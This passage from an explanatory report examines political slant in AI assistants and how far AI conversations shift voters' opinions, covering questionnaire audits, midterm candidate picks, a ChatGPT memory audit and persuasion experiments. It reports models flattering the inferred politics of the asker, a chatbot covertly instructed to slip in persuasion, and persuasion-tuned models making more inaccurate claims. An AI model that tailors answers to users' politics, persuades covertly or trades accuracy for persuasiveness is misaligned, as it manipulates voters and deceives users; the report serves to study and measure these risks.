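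The formula must also multiply an estimated effect by the share of people who match the group in which it was measured. The hidden persuasion in Velez and colleagues' experiment produced an effect of about 1 point on a yes-or-no version of the question, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. That is an average over everyone with the modified chatbot, including the 40% who never encountered the argument. Multiplying it by the share of people who receive political answers would count the lack of exposure twice. It should be multiplied by the share who use the assistant at all, which for ChatGPT is 44% of US adults. With persistence of 0.4, the net shift is then 0.18 points, or about 264,000 of 150 million voters. This figure is rough because the participants were paid to chat at least ten times a week and the true effect could be zero.

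### What the formula leaves out

The worked example assumes that a change in views becomes a change in votes. An average shift of 1 point can mean that one reader in 100 switched sides, but it can also mean that every reader became slightly less favourable to the tariff. In that case, only readers who were already almost evenly split between supporting and opposing it would vote differently.

People can also act differently without changing their views. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions. This raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures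 came mainly from people who already did. If voting works like signing a petition, an assistant could raise turnout on one side without any net shift in opinion. However, voting takes more effort than signing, and these participants were paid to talk to a model instructed to persuade them.

People who discuss politics with an assistant may have already made up their minds. Velez and colleagues point out that they are probably the most politically engaged people, whose views are hardest to change. Such conversations are also rare. In late September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Timing could increase their influence, however. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that users seek more political information near elections, when any effect has less time to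 fade before the vote.

A party that believes assistants are hurting it can respond by buying advertisements, complaining to the companies or publishing material for the assistants' search tools to find. Users can also react. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people whose chatbot argued against them rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as the control group during the study. A slant too slight to notice would provoke less resistance, so it might last longer than a stronger one.

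Opposite slants can cancel nationally while each sways its own users. If one company's assistant turns 300,000 users against the tariff and a rival's turns 300,000 in favour, the net shift is zero, yet 600,000 people hold a different view because of the product they used. If the first assistant is more popular in Minnesota and the second in Texas, the slants do not cancel within either state, and both could affect local races. The models in Barmettler's questionnaire were similar, which suggests that such a national balance is unlikely at present, but a national average alone could not rule it out.

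## Political slant in what assistants write

The slants of rival assistants can cancel out only if they point in opposite directions. Researchers have tested which way each model leans by giving it questionnaires and writing tasks, comparing its answers to opposing requests, asking readers to rate its answers, and making it vote. Most tests find a similar left-of-centre lean across companies. Some find a centrist model, a right-leaning one or hardly any slant, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks.

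### Questionnaires

The most common way to measure political slant is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A formula turns the answers into two scores between −10 and 10, one for economic left and right and one for libertarian and authoritarian views. For *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the test to seven openly available models in 14 languages, wording the request in 11 ways. The larger models in each family scored further towards the libertarian left, especially in English. Answers in Turkish, Polish, Slovenian and Persian often stayed nearer the centre or moved right.

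Commercial models lean the same way. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the Compass, a shorter Pew quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. The survey questions allow a more meaningful score because Pew knows how Democrats and Republicans answered them. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 57% to 63% of these questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 that divide the parties most.

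The researchers then varied the stated politics of the person asking. On the 500 most divisive questions, the models' answers had been closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. When the request began with the words "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. When the asker was presented as a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no party mentioned, the models picked the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time. When asked to describe this person, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic.

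A questionnaire score therefore partly reflects how a model adapts to the kind of person who gives questionnaires to models. A user who says nothing about their politics may well get the same default answers as the researcher, so the lean is not an illusion. The movement to the right is larger partly because a model that is already closer to Democrats on 75% of questions can move at most 25 points further left. Still, the default score is a poor guide to the answers a declared conservative will get.

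Political quizzes also can't score a model that refuses to answer them, though its answers to ordinary questions may still have a slant. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. Barmettler had to leave Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the Swiss questionnaire results because it declined 83.6% of the questions.

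### Writing tasks and readers' ratings

People often ask assistants to write something but rarely give them multiple-choice quizzes. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from such writing requests. It combines 3,916 templates from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues that users had raised. Another model graded the stance of each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con". An answer about the tariff that focused on prices and gave the factory jobs one sentence would probably count as "mostly con".

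The researchers tested eight models from four families in late 2024. On at least 70% of the issues, each model took the same stance in at least half of its texts, though the requests hadn't asked for one. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, and on 111 of them its usual stance was for or against rather than neutral. Few people would object to some of these stances, such as those on domestic violence and white supremacy, but others concern contested subjects such as gender-inclusive language. The stances were very similar across all eight models, and on a subset of 20 issues every model was much closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

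This is better evidence about everyday use than a quiz, but 20 issues is a small sample for comparing parties, and the models are now old. The scale also records only overall stance, so two texts could both count as neutral and still lead with different facts.

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested six newer models for The Washington Post. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers. Even Grok and Arya, which have a conservative image, leaned left more often than not. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases.

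A news digest, AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, adds that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and that the Post allowed the models just 30 words. Such a tight limit encourages one-sided answers because a second argument may not fit, so the 80% is probably higher than the share ChatGPT's users see. But Gemini usually gave both sides under the same limit, so the limit can't explain the difference between the two models.

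All these scores depend on someone's rules for what counts as left or right. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead had users from both parties rate the answers. Barmettler cites their work as evidence that users see the models as left-leaning. Such ratings can pick up wording and emphasis that a stance scale misses, and a slant that both parties notice is hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint. But the ratings measure perception, so a reader with mistaken beliefs may find an accurate answer slanted. Readers shown a single answer are also unlikely to notice that it begins with prices rather than jobs.

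### Votes on real proposals and candidates

Barmettler used the official booklets that help Swiss voters decide on national proposals to check whether models that lean left on a questionnaire also vote left. All 66 models were to the left of parliament's centre on the questionnaire, which 184 members of parliament had also answered. The further right a party was, the less the leading models generally agreed with it.

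That pattern disappeared on 48 real referendums. The eight leading models that could be compared on both tests agreed most, on average, with parties of the centre and centre-right. They were 22 points closer to Die Mitte, a centrist party, than to the Social Democrats, whereas on the questionnaire they had been 4 points closer to the Social Democrats. Barmettler describes the models as progressive in principle but centrist in practice.

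Barmettler's preferred explanation is that real proposals have drawbacks. A model that rejects more proposals once their drawbacks are visible will agree less with the left-wing parties, which recommend change more often. This may be right, but the tests also differed in format, with four possible answers on the questionnaire and only two in the referendums. At least one questionnaire item was also concrete. It asked about a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month and came with arguments for and against, while the main referendum test supplied only a short summary.

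Models look less centrist when tested on votes from elsewhere in Europe. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen (2026) had models vote on thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models were left-leaning or centrist, with a clear bias against right-conservative parties. Having models vote on concrete proposals therefore doesn't reliably remove the lean. The Swiss results better support the narrower conclusion that a model's questionnaire score poorly predicts its votes.

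An assistant's answers can also depend on the language of the question and how much information comes with it. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on nearly every referendum, while a Mistral model did so on only half. Gemini refused to answer on 98% of the votes when given a short German summary, but on only 13% when given the full booklet.

In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American midterm races. The models could search the web and were told to name one candidate and not to hedge. Each model answered 1,437 times, and *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts. When the models named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97.4% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 91.7% of the time. These percentages exclude 313 refusals by GPT, 375 refusals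 by Grok, and a few independents. As a share of all answers, GPT picked Democrats 75% of the time and Grok picked Republicans 66% of the time.

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the picks did not simply follow local opinion. But Convovo ran the test through the interface for software developers. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question, so their users would not have seen this preference by asking it.

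### How companies test their own models

Anthropic compares how a model treats opposing political views. For example, it might ask the model for the case for a tariff in one prompt and the case against it in another. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that a model would score poorly if it defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 96%. Anthropic has published the method and the prompts, so outsiders can repeat the test.

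This is a good way to find out whether people who already hold opposing views get equal help. It is less informative about voters who ask a neutral question and leave the emphasis to the model. A score of 95% also doesn't show whether the remaining failures mostly favour one side.

OpenAI looks for several kinds of bias within each answer. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, written from viewpoints that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, checks whether the answer

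- dismisses the user's political view,
- amplifies the stance in the question,
- presents political opinions as the model's own,
- covers one side more fully than the other without a request to do so, or
- refuses to answer without a valid reason.

The grader gives an overall score from 0 to 1. By this measure, the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than the models before them. Emotionally charged liberal questions drew more bias than charged conservative ones. The check on one-sided coverage comes closest to measuring the problem with the tariff answer, but the overall score doesn't record which side an answer favors, so it can't show whether biased answers mostly help the same party.

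OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any signs of political bias. The total includes responses on non-political subjects such as recipes, homework and computer code. OpenAI doesn't give a daily total, but assuming ChatGPT produced 2.5 billion responses a day, up to 250,000 of them could show signs of political bias, or about 90 million a year.

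The share of political responses that are biased must be higher than 0.01%, because only a small part of all responses are political. Röttger and colleagues classed about 32,100 of 1.77 million opening requests, or 1.8%, as relevant to political issues. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar and all the biased responses were political, up to 0.56% of political responses would be biased, or 1 in 180. If only 0.5% of responses were political, which is roughly the share of American conversations with Claude that concern elections or voting, up to 2% of them would be biased, or 1 in 50.

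The grader, GPT-5 thinking, is OpenAI's own model and may share blind spots with the models it grades. It could therefore miss some slant, which makes even a rate of 1 in 50 less reassuring. The result also depends on how high a response must score to count as showing signs of bias. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero under its strict rubric, so the estimate presumably uses a cut-off above zero.

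The evaluation also leaves out web search, which can change an answer considerably. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models read when voters asked about Senate races. It found that Claude relied on Wikipedia, while Grok favoured the New York Times. Bot Mutiny reports that in Convovo's test, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers.

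Counting biased responses is a poor way to measure a slight slant that many responses share. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers about the tariff, each with a slant between −3 and 3. If ten answers have a slant of 3 and the rest have a slant of 0, a grader will flag 1% of the answers, and the average slant will be 0.03. If every answer has a slant of 0.1 instead, the grader might flag none of them, but the average slant will be more than three times as large.

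### Why the results conflict

The table compares the main independent tests.

| Test | What the model had to produce | Newest models include | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions (Törnberg and Schimmel) | A choice among fixed answers | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Left, but mostly right for a declared Republican |
| Writing tasks (Röttger and colleagues) | A complete text | GPT-4o-mini | Left on the 20 issues compared |
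| Washington Post test (Schaul) | 30 words | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Left for most, balanced for Gemini |
| Swiss referendums (Barmettler) | Yes or no | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Centre |
| Midterm races (林) | One name | GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 | Left for GPT, right for Grok |
| Field audit (Algorithms+Elections Project) | An ordinary answer in a user's account | ChatGPT in November 2026 | Memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party |

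Forcing a choice between parties exaggerates a slant. A model that rates the Democrat only slightly higher in every race will still name the Democrat every time, so GPT-6.1 Sol's 97.4% measures how consistent its preference is, not how strong. When voters used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT for advice, it recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. The referendums also forced a choice, but between a proposal and the status quo, and a cautious model can look centrist on such a test whatever its views on principles.

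The tests also differ in what information about the user they give the model. Most give none, so they measure its default answer. They often also leave out the instructions that the consumer app gives the model, which explains how a model can endorse hundreds of candidates through the developer interface while the app refuses to.

Grok's slant is the least consistent. It leaned left more often than not in the Post's test and chose Republicans in Convovo's. Forum AI tested chatbots on more than 3,100 news questions, and The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers leaned mainly right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left. Web search may explain part of this inconsistency. 林 reports that when Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times in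 441 of the 479 races. Because Convovo made both changes at once, the effect of search alone is unknown.

On balance, the evidence indicates that most models lean left of centre when they know nothing about the user. The lean appears in quizzes, essays and parliamentary votes, and in models from different countries. Its strength in everyday answers is much less certain, because the tests with the most dramatic results least resemble everyday use. The tests measure distance from particular voters, parties or rules, so none of them settles whether a politically neutral answer exists.

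The similarity between companies could come from shared training material. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a study by Ceron and colleagues, which found that the political texts used in both pre-training and later training were mostly left-leaning. Barmettler thinks the later training is the more likely cause, because models start near the centre and move left when developers fine-tune them. Chinese and Western models were also close together on the Swiss questionnaire, as were open and closed ones.

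Grok may now be an exception, but far fewer people use it than ChatGPT (8% of American adults, compared with 44%). If the two had equally strong but opposite slants, and their users asked about politics equally often, Grok would offset less than a fifth of ChatGPT's influence.

### Summaries of the news

An assistant's slant can also come from how it rewrites someone else's text. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. They used the built-in AI of three browsers (Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet) to summarise every article. A language model then rated the articles and summaries for ideological bias and stance towards each party.

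The summaries were usually less partisan than the articles. About 31% of the ideologically biased articles got a more neutral summary, while only 2.6% of the neutral articles got a biased one. This doesn't contradict the other tests, because a model answering an open question has to choose its own emphasis, without an article to follow.

The browsers softened 41.2% of the articles that favoured Republicans and 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the shares were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Edge showed the largest gap, softening 53% of pro-Republican articles and 24% of anti-Republican ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may simply express support and hostility in different ways, which would make some easier to tone down than others.

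The browsers made the coverage of Republicans less negative overall, even though these percentages seem to show that they hurt Republicans. The sample contained 4,203 anti-Republican articles and only 835 pro-Republican ones, so an average browser softened about 950 of the hostile articles and 344 of the favourable ones. A reader of mostly conservative outlets could have the opposite experience. The result also depends on the baseline, which here is the original article. Someone who would otherwise have read only the headline might be better or worse informed by the summary.

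### Answers in users' own accounts

In all of these tests except the browser study, researchers or companies submitted the questions themselves. For its field audit of ChatGPT, the Algorithms+Elections Project used the real accounts of 160 participants in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. They installed a browser extension that submitted each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration or local election news. Others were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most.

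ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even under the same setting, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from this ordinary variation. They measured how much the answers with memory differed in slant from those without it, then subtracted the typical difference between two answers under the same setting. The two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, saw all four answers together in random order.

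The figure of 0.12 standard deviations counts changes in either direction. The average movement towards the user's own party was 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points on the scale from −3 to 3. The direction is less certain than the size, because a movement this large towards the user's party would arise by chance less than 1 time in 20, compared with less than 1 in 1,000 for the overall difference.

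In two examples, the rating changed much more than average. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 (leaning Democratic) with memory off and 0 with memory on. For a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was the defence of democracy, the rating went from 0 without memory to −3 with it, and in the second case the assistant recommended the Democratic candidate. Both of the audit's outright recommendations came with memory on.

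Memory had the largest effect on answers to questions about the news. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that it also made answers 3% shorter and made them cite government websites slightly less often. These differences are too small to explain much of the slant.

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is far smaller than the reversals Törnberg and Schimmel produced by naming a party in the question. Someone's chat history may contain only hints of their politics, and ChatGPT could give a balanced answer, whereas the questionnaire required a choice. An earlier experiment, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), supplied such hints by giving ChatGPT invented users' remarks on subjects such as abortion and guns. The Princeton researchers used what their participants had actually told ChatGPT. They may still have underestimated the effect of personalisation, because turning memory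 off does not hide everything about a user from the model.

The audit's main comparison takes the difference between results with memory on and with memory off, so it can't detect a slant that all users share. If ChatGPT leans left for everyone, that lean is in both sets of results and cancels out. The small effect of memory is therefore compatible with the left-of-centre default that other researchers found. An advantage of this method is that any steady lean in the two AI judges also cancels out.

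The two kinds of slant affect a population differently. Suppose ChatGPT has equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users, and memory moves each group's answers 0.08 points towards its own party. The average answer stays the same, but the gap between the two groups' answers widens by 0.16 points. If users' opinions follow the answers, Democrats and Republicans move further apart, but the average opinion doesn't change. If 60% of users were Democrats and 40% Republicans, the average answer would move left by only 0.016 points, and the gap would still widen by 0.16.

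A shared slant has the opposite effect. If every answer leans left by 0.08 points, the average moves left by the full 0.08 and the gap between the parties doesn't change. When answers already share a slant, personalisation can make some of them more balanced. The Ohio Republican's answer moved from the Democratic side to the midpoint, while the Michigan Democrat's moved from the midpoint to the far end of the scale.

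## How much one conversation changes a person's views

A slant in an assistant's answers affects a population only if it shifts people's opinions. In most experiments on this subject, researchers instruct a model to change people's minds, and the effects are large. In a few, the model only informs or summarises, as in the tariff case, and the effects are much smaller.

### Models with instructions to persuade

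*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the position, or 15.2 points closer if they had disagreed with it at the start. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 3 points more.

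Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied voter support in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, then said whom they would choose if the election were that day. Americans who had talked with the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Kamala Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump model. The corresponding difference for Donald Trump was 2.2 points in favor of those who had talked with the pro-Trump model. The differences were 8.4 and 9.8 points for the two Canadian candidates, and 9.5 and 6.3 points for the two Polish ones.

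These figures compare two models that argued in opposite directions, so the effect of either model alone is smaller. When Lin and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the conversation, the pro-Harris model had moved people 2.1 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump model had moved people 1.4 points toward Trump. The American effects may be the smallest because most Americans already had firm opinions of both candidates.

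Much of the persuasion seems to come from facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, and supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. In Canada, an instruction to avoid facts cut the gain for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, from 7.2 points to 2.5.

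The amount of information also matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The researchers then limited a model to messages of human length, sent at human speed. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the model did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

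However, telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four newer models and found no overall gain. The instruction reduced the effect of one of them, GPT-4.1, from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

Changes to a model's training can also make it more persuasive. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points more than the version from August 2024. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that using 100 times as much computing power in pre-training would add only 3.2 points. They also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the openly available models.

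### The loss of accuracy

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Across the study, 81% of their claims were mostly accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move people's views an estimated 15.9 points, with 30% of the claims inaccurate.

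False claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Listeners don't seem to notice the errors. In the contest between AI and human experts, the share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's impression that the speaker had lied.

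An argument doesn't need falsehoods or psychological tricks to persuade, and this finding matters for the tariff answer. An accurate answer with eight facts about prices and one about jobs has much of what made these models effective, even if nobody meant it to persuade.

### Why these results are a poor guide to ordinary use

In these experiments, researchers choose the subject and pay people to discuss it with a model that argues for one side. In ordinary use, people rarely spend nine minutes debating a policy with an assistant, and most assistants will mention the other side. The participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The control groups had an unrelated conversation or none at all, whereas in everyday life a voter without an assistant might well have read a newspaper article about the same subject.

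Velez and colleagues found that the size of the shift depends on the setting. Eight weeks of subtle argument about basic income shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted a different group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

Part of the gap exists because many people never encountered the quiet argument. Velez and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the average effect by how much the hidden instruction changed the share of participants who encountered the argument. The effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The quiet argument was also much shorter. In a typical conversation, the quiet chatbot's sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, while the openly persuasive chatbot wrote 212.

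The size of the effect may also depend on who takes part. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested open persuasion about basic income on Prolific, a paid survey website. Views shifted by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other, compared with 0.36 among the registered voters in the main experiment. The two tests differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that Prolific users are easier to persuade, but many of the studies that found large effects also recruited there.

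### When nobody tells the model to persuade

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of a default slant. Its 1,912 American participants read summaries of two historical events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher, with no political instructions. All the summaries were accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

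The average score was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading GPT-4o's default summaries. The difference of 0.14 standard deviations is about four times the effect of eight weeks of quiet argument. When the researchers had GPT-4o write from a liberal point of view, the average rose to 3.67. The default summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, even though nobody had requested a slant.

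The evidence for this default effect is fairly weak. The effect was statistically significant for the sample as a whole, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The experiment covered only two events, both protests by groups that the left usually supports. Further tests showed that GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events in a liberal way, but the researchers didn't measure whether those summaries changed anyone's opinions. The effect was also measured relative to Wikipedia, so the same summaries could have had a larger effect or none compared with a different encyclopedia.

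AI summaries above search results reach more people than chatbots do. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone assigned the same topic saw the same twelve results: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw an AI summary that described only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries moved attitudes towards the side they presented by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, or 0.25 to 0.27 standard deviations. They had a smaller effect on support for related laws, at 0.04 to 0.23 standard deviations, and this effect was clear only for the summaries about harms.

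The summaries contained only information from the search results, so selection and emphasis were enough to change people's attitudes, even with the opposing evidence on the same page. But the researchers made the summaries completely one-sided, and participants couldn't click on any of the results. An ordinary summary with a mild slant would probably have a smaller effect.

In a side test with a milder contrast, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account of its advantages and disadvantages. Those who heard the favourable account ended up 0.17 standard deviations more positive than those who heard the balanced one. Like the tariff case, this test compares a slanted answer with a balanced one rather than with no answer. But here the slant was deliberate, and the researchers chose the subject.

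A slanted assistant can also influence people while they write. Xu and colleagues cite research in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' attitudes towards the position the suggestions favoured. If something similar happens when an assistant polishes a post about the tariff and makes it more emphatic, the user may come to hold the stronger opinion that the post expresses.

### The effects on one scale

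These experiments use different scales, but most results can be converted to points out of 100. A five-point scale has four steps, so each step is worth 25 points, and the 0.1-point difference between Wikipedia and GPT-4o becomes 2.5 points.

| Experiment | What the model did | Points out of 100 | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI against human experts (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | Argued for one side | 13.9 | – |
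| One open conversation on basic income (Velez and colleagues) | Argued for one side | 12 | 0.36 |
| 707 political positions (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | Argued for one side | 9.4 | – |
| Search summaries, effect on attitudes (Xu and colleagues) | Described only benefits or only harms | 7.5 to 8 | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Social media (Velez and colleagues) | Gave a favourable account instead of a balanced one | – | 0.17 |
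| Historical events (Shu and colleagues) | Wrote a default summary | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| Eight weeks of quiet argument (Velez and colleagues) | Mentioned basic income in passing | 1 | 0.034 |

A simple rule converts these shifts into the number of people who change sides. If a population is evenly split and its opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves about 4 people in 100 to the other side. By this rule, 1.4 people in 100 would change sides after the quiet argument and 14 after the open conversation. Velez and colleagues measured 1 and 21 on a yes-or-no version of one question, so the rule is only approximate. For the default summaries of history, it predicts 5 or 6 people in 100.

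### How long a change lasts

Most people drift back towards their earlier views after a persuasive conversation, but part of the change usually remains after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. On a five-point scale, support rose by 0.36 points immediately and was still 0.21 points higher five weeks later. The table compares this result with those of the other experiments with follow-up surveys. The figure for Lin and colleagues comes from a summary of their study.

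| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Political positions (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| College fees for immigrants (Chen, Kalla and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Elections (Lin and colleagues) | More than a month | About a third |
| AI against human experts (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

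How much of the effect appears to last also depends on how researchers measure it. In the experiment on college fees, about 13 people in 100 switched to supporting the policy immediately after the conversation, but five weeks later the figure was only about 5 in 100. By that count, 38% of the effect remained rather than 57%. Someone who moved from mild opposition to mild support can easily return to opposing the policy while remaining somewhat more favourable to it than before. Votes depend on whether people support or oppose something, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for an election.

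In the longest follow-up, the effect of the AI conversations fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also had AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 21 pence more per person than a neutral conversation did. When people had a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

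### The cost of getting people to listen

In the political scientist John Zaller's theory of political persuasion, a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Most AI experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated what it would cost a political campaign to get people to receive it.

Researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk with a chatbot, which produced 55 conversations. Including the cost of running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If 5 in 100 people changed their minds, as in the college fees experiment after five weeks, each persuaded voter would cost $74. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered that cost to $53, and recruiting them on Prolific lowered it to $48. The researchers estimated that ordinary video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded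 voter.

The comparison favours the chatbot because the researchers assumed that only 1% of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to real life, but made no such reduction for the chatbot. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. With the median estimate, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

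Chatbot campaigns are also hard to expand. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen, Kalla and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

Newer models have become better at persuading people who listen to them. In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. When Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the comparison with newer models, the chatbots raised support for the college fees policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. The chatbots also raised support for the minimum wage policy by more, 13.6 points compared with 5.9, although the advertisement figure came from the earlier study and was adjusted for differences between the samples.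 But these experiments paid people to take part, so they don't measure how many people would listen to a chatbot without being paid.

### When the user asks first

A company does not have to pay for the attention of people who already use its assistant, so the cost that limits a campaign does not apply when those people ask about politics. Pew's 8% estimate alone amounts to about 20 million such users, nearly 20 times the number of conversations the Meta advertisement could have produced among half of the country's adults.

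Another limit is that people rarely ask about any one political issue. On Velez and colleagues' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. The midterm elections were the subject of 1,501 of 202,521 conversations, or about one for every two participants over eight weeks, and the researchers were paying people to use the chatbot. They had chosen basic income partly because it fits naturally into conversations about work and money, but after five weeks only a third of the people with the modified chatbot had encountered the argument. The researchers then added suggested questions and economic news to the platform to create more chances for the argument to come up.

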